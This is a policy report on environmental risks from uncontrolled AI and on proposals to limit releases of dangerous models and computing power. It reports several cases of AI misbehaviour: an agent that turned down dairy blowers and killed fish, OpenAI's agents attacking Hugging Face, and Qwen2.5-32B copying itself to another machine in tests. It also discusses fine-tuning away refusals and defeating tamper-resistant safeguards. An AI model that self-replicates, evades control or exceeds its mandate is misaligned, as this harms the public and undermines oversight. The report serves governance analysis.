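Early discovery makes a great difference. Divers found the same seaweed in two places in southern California in 2000, and the authorities had removed all of it by 2006. The removal cost more than $7 million, which would bankrupt most pond-supply shops.

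### Unauthorised environmental projects

Some people change the environment deliberately because they think they are helping it. In July 2012, the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate from a fishing boat in the Pacific, west of Canada's Haida Gwaii islands. Iron fertilises the floating algae at the bottom of the ocean's food chain. The company hoped to revive the salmon and to sell credits for the carbon the algae absorbed. A village on the islands had provided about C$2.5 million for the project.

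The company had no permit to release the iron, and countries had already agreed, through treaties on ocean dumping and biodiversity, to allow such work only for legitimate research. Canadian officials opened an investigation. Satellites recorded an unusually large algal bloom that summer. Supporters credited the iron with a strong salmon run the following year, but one uncontrolled release isn't enough to separate the iron's effect from the ocean's normal variation. A village using a rented boat had carried out an experiment over a large stretch of sea, and hardly anyone learned anything from it. No one has demonstrated lasting damage.

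In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, launched two balloons in Mexico, each carrying less than ten grams of sulphur dioxide, a gas that forms reflective particles and can cool the Earth if it gets high enough. Mexico responded by announcing a ban on such experiments. By comparison, the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo released roughly 15 million tonnes of the gas, more than a trillion times as much as one balloon carried, and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two.

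AI could help with almost every part of these projects except the physical work that changes the environment. An agent might write the business plan, find investors, charter the boat and draft an answer to the regulator. It might also encourage an enthusiast whom others would have discouraged, which would worsen the unilateralist's curse by adding more optimists. But somebody still has to load 100 tonnes of powder and sail it out to sea, and the supplier, the crew and the harbour master could each ask what it is for.

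An uncontrolled system could carry out such a project only by hiring people, which is conceivable because people often accept paid work from strangers online. But the project would be slow, expensive and easy to interrupt, and it is hard to see what ordinary goal would lead a system to attempt it. No reported case comes close to this. A more realistic concern is a person pursuing a bad idea with an AI system's help, in which case the person is still in control.

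### Energy use

An uncontrolled AI system uses electricity wherever it runs, even if it controls no industrial equipment. If such a system took over 10,000 servers, each drawing 10 kilowatts (about what a machine with eight data-centre graphics cards needs at full load), together they would draw 100 megawatts. Over a year, they would use about 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh).

Servers drawing 100 megawatts all year would use roughly 0.2% of the electricity that the world's data centres used in 2025. Schön and colleagues cite an estimate of about 60 gigawatts for data-centre demand in 2023, which would make the share 0.17%. If each kilowatt-hour produces 0.45 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which is close to the world average, the servers would add about 400,000 tonnes a year. The world's energy system emits around 38 billion tonnes a year, nearly 100,000 times as much.

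Even this figure is probably too high. Hijacked servers were presumably already switched on and would have used some of that power anyway, and the system would add even less if it displaced its victims' own work. The example also assumes an enormous intrusion, since ten thousand such servers contain 80,000 graphics cards, about half a percent of the 15 to 20 million that Guan and colleagues estimate NVIDIA shipped in four years. To reach a tenth of data-centre demand, the system would need about half a million servers, containing at least a fifth of those cards.

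At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each server would also cost its owner $8,760 a year, and a company that suddenly finds its best machines too busy to do its own work will want to know why. Criminals have hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency for years, and owners often discover them this way. Energy use is therefore more useful for detecting an uncontrolled system than as a reason to fear one.

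### Ranking the routes

The table ranks the routes by how much environmental damage a small actor's system could plausibly contribute to, how hard that damage is to undo, and how good the evidence is. In each column, 1 marks the most damage, the damage that is hardest to undo, or the best evidence.

| Route | Scale of damage | Difficulty of undoing it | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and water systems | 2 | 2 | 1 |
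| Living organisms | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Unauthorised projects | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Energy use | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Living organisms rank first for scale and reversibility because they are the only entry in the table that can multiply. One square metre of seaweed spread to thousands of hectares, whereas a spill becomes diluted as it moves downstream. But the evidence that AI makes such an event more likely is poor. It consists of one trial on models that are now old, which had a null result, and an inference about purchasing.

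The evidence is strongest for industrial and water systems, because attackers have already used AI against a water utility and perhaps against American controllers. So far, AI has made attackers faster and helped guide their attacks, but none of the documented cases involving AI ended in pollution. The damage would usually be local. The Rhine recovered from the Sandoz fire over the following years, helped by an expensive international clean-up programme, but a species that lives in only one stream might not recover from similar damage.

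The bottom two places are less certain. Energy use ranks above unauthorised projects for difficulty of undoing because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, while an algal bloom fades within months. The quantity of carbon is tiny, however. Energy use also ranks second for evidence because the arithmetic is simple, but that evidence supports the conclusion that the danger is small.

When the operator is small, industrial and water systems deserve the most attention, even though organisms could do worse damage. An AI agent needs people's help to move a living plant or load a ship, and each helper may refuse. Once someone has connected the agent to a pump, it can run the pump without further help.

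## Proposals to limit the release of dangerous models

The two dairy contractors connected their agent to the blowers themselves, but they had a capable model only because its developer had published the weights. Developers and governments have proposed ways to limit the release of dangerous models, from tests that leave the decision with the developer to outright export bans. All of these measures have to work before a model's weights are published.

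### Why publication is a one-way decision

After the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, its distributors eventually withdrew the model, but it still circulates widely.

Taking a model off the main download sites is still worth doing. Careless operators tend to use whatever is easiest to find, so a takedown may stop some of them, though it won't stop anyone looking for that particular model.

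Because of the unilateralist's curse, a developer who decides not to publish a dangerous model only delays its release until somebody else publishes an equally capable one. The more developers who could publish, the shorter the delay. Suppose ten developers have the same dangerous model, each has the same chance of publishing it in any given month, and the average wait for any one of them is 18 months. The first publication would then come after an average of 18 divided by ten, or 1.8 months. If one developer promised never to publish, the average wait would rise to only 2 months. With three developers instead of ten, it would be 6 months, and one promise would extend it to 9. One developer's restraint therefore causes the longest delay soon after a capability appears, when few developers have it.

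### Testing before release with the safeguards off

The mildest proposal is that developers test a model before publishing its weights, without the safeguards that a downloader could avoid. A hosted model often has filters that check requests and answers, but these stay on the developer's servers when someone downloads the weights. The downloader can also train the model to stop refusing requests, so developers have to do the same to test it thoroughly.

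*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before publishing their weights in August 2025. The company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "high" danger level. The altered model might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models.

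DeepSeek adopted this approach more recently. In December 2025, Transformer complained that the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model mentioned no pre-release safety tests. On 3 December 2026, the company published a policy under which it may withhold the weights of models it considers too dangerous. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will rate each model separately in each area, so a model with mediocre overall scores could still face the strictest conditions because of one skill. The table combines accounts from Exame, AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* and the business magazine Inc. Russia.

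| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight models | The policy's ordinary checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight models, but below the leading closed ones | Further assessment, and approval by the company's AI ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A documented margin of safety |

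If DeepSeek cannot show a margin of safety for an L3 model, it can delay publication, publish a different version or limit some of the model's abilities. It decides separately whether to offer the model through its own website and servers, where it can still monitor customers and update the safeguards.

The policy is a real change from DeepSeek's position in July 2026, when its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that even the most powerful models would be open and that he saw no advantage in closed ones. But it does not close any particular model, and the company judges its own products. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that DeepSeek acknowledges its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. According to Exame, DeepSeek will run the tests with the protections of its online service switched off. That removes the filters but not necessarily the refusals trained into the weights,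 whereas OpenAI's test removed both.

A more basic weakness is that the levels are relative to other companies' models. When the leading closed models improve, an ability that puts a model at L3 today may put it at L2 a few months later, though the ability is just as dangerous to a waterworks. DeepSeek could reply that a model no better than those already public adds little danger. That is a fair defence of one release, but small increases can add up over many releases. If each of ten releases is 10% more capable than the last, the tenth is 2.6 times as capable as the model before the first release. A fixed limit on the abilities of published models would prevent this, although somebody would have to decide where to set it.

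Tests also reveal only the dangers they cover, and none of the four areas includes ordinary mismanagement of physical equipment, such as turning blowers down too far.

### Staged access

Under staged access, a developer gives a new model to a few trusted users first and then to more people. If the early users find a problem, the developer can decide not to widen access. Anthropic, for example, makes Mythos Preview available only to selected organisations for defensive security work, according to Ding and Anderson.

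Open weights can't be recalled once they are published, so staged access can only delay their release, but the delay may be useful. Z.ai carried out security reviews and told organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. This gives software companies time to write fixes but doesn't give their customers time to install them, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox exploited the gap between the two. A village waterworks may need a year to install fixes, and no developer will delay a model that long.

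Model weights shared through early access can also leak. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had put the weights on a public file-sharing network, and Meta could not get them back.

A developer can avoid that risk by withholding the weights, as Alibaba did with the newest version of its flagship Qwen. Ding and Anderson connect this with growing concern over cyberattacks, but Alibaba may also have had a commercial motive. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, written in early 2025, describes how Alibaba makes money from the Qwen models by selling access and cloud computing. Customers who cannot download the best model have to pay for access to it. If the motive is commercial, Alibaba may publish weights again when that is more profitable.

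### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Refusals are fairly easy to train away because the underlying knowledge remains in the model. Developers can try to keep that knowledge out by removing certain material from the model's training text.

The best-known test of filtering dangerous material out of training data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used automatic filters to remove text about biological threats, which added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text. These models knew much less about biological threats than models trained on unfiltered data, and did as well on unrelated subjects. To imitate an attacker, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered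 models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that had received only the usual safeguards after training.

Filtering dangerous information out of the training data failed as a safeguard when the researchers put that information in the model's prompt, because the model could still understand and use it. An agent with a web browser can fetch such information itself. Filtering is therefore a better safeguard for a chatbot with no internet connection than for an agent, which is the kind of system that operators lose control of. It also has to happen before training, so it cannot fix an existing model. The method was tested on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of a leading model.

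Tencent and Moonshot AI have reduced the hacking abilities of larger models, but Ding and Anderson give no figures for the reduction. Li Xiaojian, the founder of Fangcun AI, told them that leaving offensive material out of training was a good balance of cost and effect but "not perfect".

Hacking skills are probably harder to remove from a model than knowledge of biology. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it, and both depend on programming ability, which developers want their models to have. The abilities that contribute to loss of control are harder still to remove, because long-term planning and persistence are general and aren't contained in any particular set of documents. Filtering would not have helped the dairy contractors either. Their agent used knowledge of pumps and electricity prices, and it would have done better with more knowledge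 of rivers.

### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training aims to make safeguards survive further fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes a method that simulates the attack during training. The method repeatedly makes a trial copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and measures how much of the dangerous ability returns. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. The finished model withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in the paper's tests.

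This method held up less well when other people attacked it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined it and an earlier method, and found that small changes to the attack, such as a different fine-tuning setup or a different order of training examples, could defeat protections that had looked strong. Developers can train a model only against attacks they have thought of, and anyone who downloads it can try others in private for as long as they like.

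Even an imperfect method of making a model's refusals harder to remove may deter impatient or careless operators. Fewer of them will remove the refusals if it takes a week of expert work instead of an afternoon with free software. But once one skilled person has removed them and uploaded the altered model, everyone else can download it.

Stronger refusals would probably also not prevent many accidents. The contractors, for example, asked their agent to cut an electricity bill, which few models would refuse to do.

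### Voluntary rules in Europe and America

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes some of these precautions a condition of release. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories agree not to put a model on the market unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to restrict, withdraw or recall it if the risks are unacceptable. Safeguards, including those against fine-tuning, must be strong enough for the way the developer plans to release the model. The Code mentions holding back the weights at first as one possible precaution.

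The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice names four systemic risks for every signatory to assess, which are almost the same as DeepSeek's four areas. DeepSeek also uses the phrase "systemic risk" in the title of its policy, so the European rules may have influenced a company far outside Europe. The commitment to recall a model has little effect once the weights are public, so the judgement before release matters much more for open models. The developer initially makes that judgement itself. Meta, then the leading Western publisher of open weights, declined to sign the code.

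In the United States, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models before release. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of models. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* reports that the access period is up to 30 days, down from a planned 90. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on secret tests of their hacking abilities.

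Officials completed the framework for these reviews in August 2026, but reports differ slightly on how it treats open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes an exemption for open models generally. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cites unnamed people familiar with a White House meeting on 4 August, who said officials there had stated that Chinese open-weight models would not be subject to testing, but the article also refers to an exemption for open-weight models in general. Only the broader exemption would spare American developers who publish weights. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not released the text, so outsiders could not check either version against it.

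The exemption may change little for Chinese developers, since the reviews are voluntary and a Chinese company was unlikely to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. But with the exemption, the framework would examine closed models, which their developers can still correct after release, and exclude models that nobody can correct.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of export-controlled technologies. The draft would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The banned exports would include AI tools for generating malicious code and models trained on what the state classes as core data. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of an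 advanced general-purpose model.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out three thresholds, any one of which would bring a model under the licensing rule:

- **Training computation** of at least 10^26 operations. The largest Chinese models have used about a fifth of that.
- **Size** of at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models qualified in October, including Kimi K3.
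- **World-leading ability**, meaning a place in the global top ten on a major ranking of performance, safety, usage or some other measure.

A developer can easily avoid the size limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking test could cover a fairly weak model that happens to be popular, and the draft does not specify which rankings count.

China's commerce ministry says its draft export controls on AI are meant partly to keep the technology "under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The ministry also mentioned the danger that non-state groups might obtain the technology. People who want to keep dangerous models away from small actors share these concerns, but the draft treats publication leniently. The ministry's answers to journalists, reproduced in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*,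 promise automatic licences for releasing AI technology as open source and exempt technology that is already public. The draft also does not cover selling foreigners access to a model on the company's own servers.

So the draft does not ban open weights, though officials could tighten it by narrowing the automatic licences. Public comments closed on 15 November. Exporters of the listed technologies already have to register before each export. ITHome relays a claim by a Chinese state media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and completed open releases by 22 October, within a week of the announcement. Registration at least lets the government see what is leaving the country. But as ChinaTalk points out, exempting whatever is public before the final rules may perversely encourage companies to publish large models quickly.

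The thresholds are far above the size of the models most small operators use. A model with 27 billion parameters, which fits on a single consumer graphics card, would have to be about 74 times larger to require a licence. The ministry adds that light versions of a restricted model for use on a customer's own device would not count as exports of the model's technology. An export rule also does not restrict careless operators in the exporting country, who could pollute a river there just as easily as operators abroad could pollute theirs.

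### The case for open weights

According to ChinaTalk, supporters of open models argue that these models speed up science, make AI more transparent, spread control over it and increase competition. There is good evidence for several of these claims. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that lets anyone alter and use it commercially, so hosting companies could sell access to it without asking DeepSeek and compete on price. Inc. Russia points out that if DeepSeek now withholds its best models, business customers will depend more on its servers, which is a problem for firms that must keep confidential data in-house.

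Independent safety research also relies on published weights. Guan and colleagues could build their worm only around a model they could run on their own machines, and O'Brien and colleagues needed full control of their models to attack them. DeepSeek recognises independent safety checks as a benefit of openness in its policy. If developers were the only ones able to examine models closely, everyone else would have to trust what those developers chose to disclose.

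Open weights let countries without a leading laboratory avoid depending on a foreign company that can cut them off. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty that the draft controls create for Indian businesses that use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. AiF makes a similar point about Russian developers, many of whom fine-tune Chinese models. China's government sees an advantage in supplying these models. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026).

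Open models can also help defenders, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face during the attack by OpenAI's agents. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, and other Silicon Valley leaders argue that open weights improve security. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run those models, and nearly everybody prominent in this dispute has a similar interest.

Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said in August that compulsory rules would be obsolete 48 hours after they were adopted. This is a reasonable criticism of a fixed list of forbidden models. It is less convincing against a requirement to test each new model before release, which wouldn't need rewriting every time models improved.

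### The case for limits

The main argument for limits is that a developer can delay publishing a model but cannot withdraw it after publication. Delay therefore has some value whenever a test might reveal a danger.

Suppose that testing a model for two months before release costs society $50 million in delayed benefits. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that the model has an ability that would lead to $10 billion of harm, and that the test would detect this ability 60% of the time. If the developer withholds the model whenever the test detects the ability, the test prevents an expected $120 million of harm (0.02 × 0.6 × $10 billion), more than twice its cost. But if there is a 60% chance that another developer would publish an equally dangerous model anyway, the expected saving falls to $48 million, slightly less than the cost of the delay.

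Supporters of limits tend to want rules that apply to everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for compulsory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit if its open competitors had to slow down, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives. Transformer argues that a careless release by developers in one country also gives developers elsewhere an excuse to cut corners, since dangerous models will exist anyway.

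CFG proposes a position between the two, in which a model's openness depends on its demonstrated safety. A developer might publish a weak model freely, give researchers controlled access to a stronger one and keep the most dangerous on its own servers. Most of the benefits of openness would survive, because a school, a translator or a small factory rarely needs the most capable model. Independent research on the most dangerous models would suffer most, and the scheme would need special provision for it.

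The evidence supports compulsory testing better than it supports a general ban. Tests cost little compared with training a leading model, and they harm nobody whose model passes. A ban would impose large and certain losses on careful users to prevent harms that are still mostly hypothetical, at least for the environment. It also would not stop careless customers of closed models. MJ Rathbun's operator used models from several companies, and a dairy contractor could connect a rented closed model to the blowers as easily as a downloaded one. The host of a closed model could notice the problem, but it may see only a long series of reasonable requests about electricity.

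### Free speech and borders

In the United States, a law against publishing model weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge on free speech grounds. The nearest precedents come from disputes over encryption software. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption programs, and it treated putting one on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish his. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that source code (the form of a program that people write and read) was protected expression and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on it. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. A different appeals court agreed in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

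Those cases favour publishers, but *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) favours the government. The court accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was speech, yet it upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A government could argue the same about weights. Weights are also harder to defend as expression than source code, since nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what the author meant. A publisher could answer that weights are a scientific result and that researchers study them to learn how models work.

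None of these decisions settles the question for AI models. A narrow rule, such as one that delays publication until the developer has tested for a few specific dangers, would probably be easier to defend than a ban on open weights. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so it does not stop a company from choosing to withhold a model.

The encryption dispute also shows how hard such limits are to enforce. The encryption program PGP appeared on the internet in 1991 and soon spread abroad despite the export rules. Weights are much larger files, but copying them is no harder in principle, and a rule in one country does not bind developers in another. If America alone prohibited open weights, small operators could keep downloading Chinese models, which are already more common than American ones as the starting point for new fine-tuned models. A ban by China alone would have a larger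 effect for the same reason, although developers elsewhere might try to take over the market.

Effective limits would need the agreement of at least the two countries with the strongest developers. China's commerce ministry says it wants to work with other countries on the spread of AI technology and on loss of control. Agreement on testing seems more likely than agreement on bans, because DeepSeek, the European Union and several American companies have accepted some version of testing, and it doesn't require any country to give up its industry. A rule shared by the two countries would not cover a developer in a third, but few developers elsewhere could afford to train a leading model.

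### People who already have a capable model

None of these measures takes a model away from someone who already has it. New tests apply to new releases, data filtering and tamper-resistant training apply to future models, and China's draft does not cover models that are already public. AiF assures its Russian readers that the DeepSeek models they have downloaded will keep working, as will any copies held by a criminal or a careless dairy contractor.

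A government could make it illegal to keep certain models, as it is illegal to keep certain weapons. Large companies would probably comply, and hosting sites would remove the files. But copies on private computers would be hard to detect, and looking for them would mean searching the machines of people who mostly intend no harm. It would be more practical to punish dangerous use, such as letting an AI agent control a chemical store that has no independent shut-off valve, because inspectors could visit the store and check for the valve.

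Limits on new releases would still affect these people by denying them better models. If no stronger weights appear, somebody who has Kimi K3 can get more out of it only with further training, better software and more attempts. This may hinder a saboteur, who needs skills that current open models mostly lack, but it would make almost no difference to the contractors, whose agent was already capable enough to kill the fish.

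## Proposals to limit computing power and laboratory supplies

Someone who already has a capable model may still need something they can't download, such as several hundred graphics cards or a strand of DNA. If only a few companies sell it, they can check who is buying and refuse the sale. Policymakers call such an input a chokepoint. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work once a model's weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints.

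An input is a chokepoint only if it has few sellers, the project has no substitute for it, and the sellers can tell a dangerous order from an ordinary one. The dairy contractors' project had no chokepoint. It needed one graphics card of the kind people buy for video games, and no shop could have known what the contractors would do with it.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

Training a leading model is much easier to notice. An H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might get 40% of that. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million at $2 an hour. A cloud company would almost certainly notice an order that large, so it could check the customer's identity and ownership, much as a bank does before opening an account.

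In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models. The department had not completed the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind it.

A narrower rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting American chips in third countries. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a group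 of countries that includes China, Russia and Iran.

If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers should keep records of the data centre's identity checks on its own customers.

The rule applies only above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would do about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years. But they could hold about 41 copies of Kimi K3 at 18 H100s each, a large number for a small actor.

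It is also unclear whether BIS had the authority to make this rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it this power. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it had not become law by mid-November. BIS now says its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with some mockery.

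These rules do not depend on how careful the customer is. A reckless company in Canada can rent as many chips as it can afford, but a supplier may need a licence to serve a careful company with a Chinese parent.

### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the limits keep changing. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security set conditions under which it would consider licences for certain less advanced chips. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped for use in the United States, and require the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users. By 11 May, the government had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had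 shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the chip in question, the H200.

The November rule also requires licences for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will pass the chips on. Congress may go further. In early December, legislators agreed to attach three bills on chips and chip-making equipment to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Lau and colleagues describe the ban in an updated version as permanent.

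Enforcement is slow. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (The Korea Times, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The department did not add the company to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026.

These controls affect most small actors indirectly, if at all. Chinese companies publish many of the models that small operators download, so a shortage of chips in China might delay the next strong open-weight model. It might also lead those companies to design models that need less computing power, which small operators could run more easily.

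### Checks built into the hardware

Governments could rely less on sellers' paperwork if they could check the chips' locations remotely. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated this method on H100s.

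The Chip Security Act, also attached to the defence bill, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for government audits.

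A chip's location does not reveal what it is computing. In *Part III*, the last of three reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a more ambitious design, which no law requires. A separate processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure would verifiably report what the AI chip had done, and could also enforce rules on what it did next. Countries that didn't trust each other could each supply one of two such processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed.

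An international body would oversee the factories, register the relevant chips and data centres, and inspect a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examine one device in a thousand and a saboteur has tampered with *n* devices, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is 63% for a thousand tampered devices but only 1% for ten. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, and small actors would need only a single leaked copy. They accept that malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but respond that the system would govern the most powerful models, which they consider the largest source of international security risks.

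### What controls on computing miss

A rule on new sales does not cover machines that people already own. Millions of data-centre graphics cards are already in use, and few if any have a processor of the kind Aarne and Petrie describe. Consumer cards are even more numerous, and Aarne and Petrie think a future agreement could probably exempt them. Small rentals are not covered either, since renting one card, at a dollar or two an hour, is far below any proposed limit.

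Customers can also spread training over many sites. BIS counts data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads, but it is harder to add up what one customer rents from unrelated companies. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines across three continents. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this run, which used a trillion tokens, took about 6 × 10^22 operations, or roughly 1/1,700 of 10^26. Smaller models can evidently be trained this way, but nobody has shown that a leading model can.

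Identity checks also fail when a thief uses the account of an honest customer who passed them, or when a worm takes over someone's server.

### Legal thresholds for developers

A law can also regulate developers directly rather than through their suppliers. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so legislators can impose duties on those that do. Most such laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the duties apply. In the European Union, the developer must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The American state laws require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report incidents.

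| Law | Training computation | Annual revenue | Small actors who fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force for these models since August 2025 | More than 10^25 operations | No minimum | Anyone who only runs a model, nearly everyone who fine-tunes one, and developers of smaller models |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | More than $500 million for the full duties | The same, plus a start-up that trains with 2 × 10^25; one that exceeds 10^26 on low revenue has lighter duties |
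| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million, after amendments that brought it close to California's law | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Appears to follow California | Appears to follow California | Probably the same as in California |

The dairy contractors, the university group and the manufacturer with three hundred employees would fall below all four thresholds. The European Commission can still designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk. Under its guidelines, someone who alters a model takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original model. Removing a model's refusals uses a tiny fraction of that amount.

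Legislators meant to spare small firms, and requiring a catastrophe plan from a two-person firm that adjusts blowers would make little sense. A more serious problem is that models below the threshold can already do worrying things. In the Pan group's tests, for example, Qwen2.5-32B often copied itself to a machine it had access to. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.5 × 10^24 training operations, roughly a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The largest Chinese models, at about 2 × 10^25, exceed the European threshold but not the American ones.

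### How quickly thresholds erode

As training methods improve, a given capability requires less computation, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective at restricting it. If the required computation falls by a factor of *g* each year, it takes ln 10 / ln *g* years to fall tenfold, which is 2.1 years when *g* is 3 and 1.3 years when *g* is 6. The table shows this decline for a capability that needs 10^26 operations today.

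| Years from now | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After one year, a new developer could reach this capability without having any duties under California's threshold. In the sixfold case, the computing power needed would be well below the European threshold after two years. At the threefold rate, it would fall to 10^24 operations after 4.2 years. By the earlier arithmetic, that would cost about $1.4 million even if chips became no cheaper, and the manufacturer might be able to pay that much.

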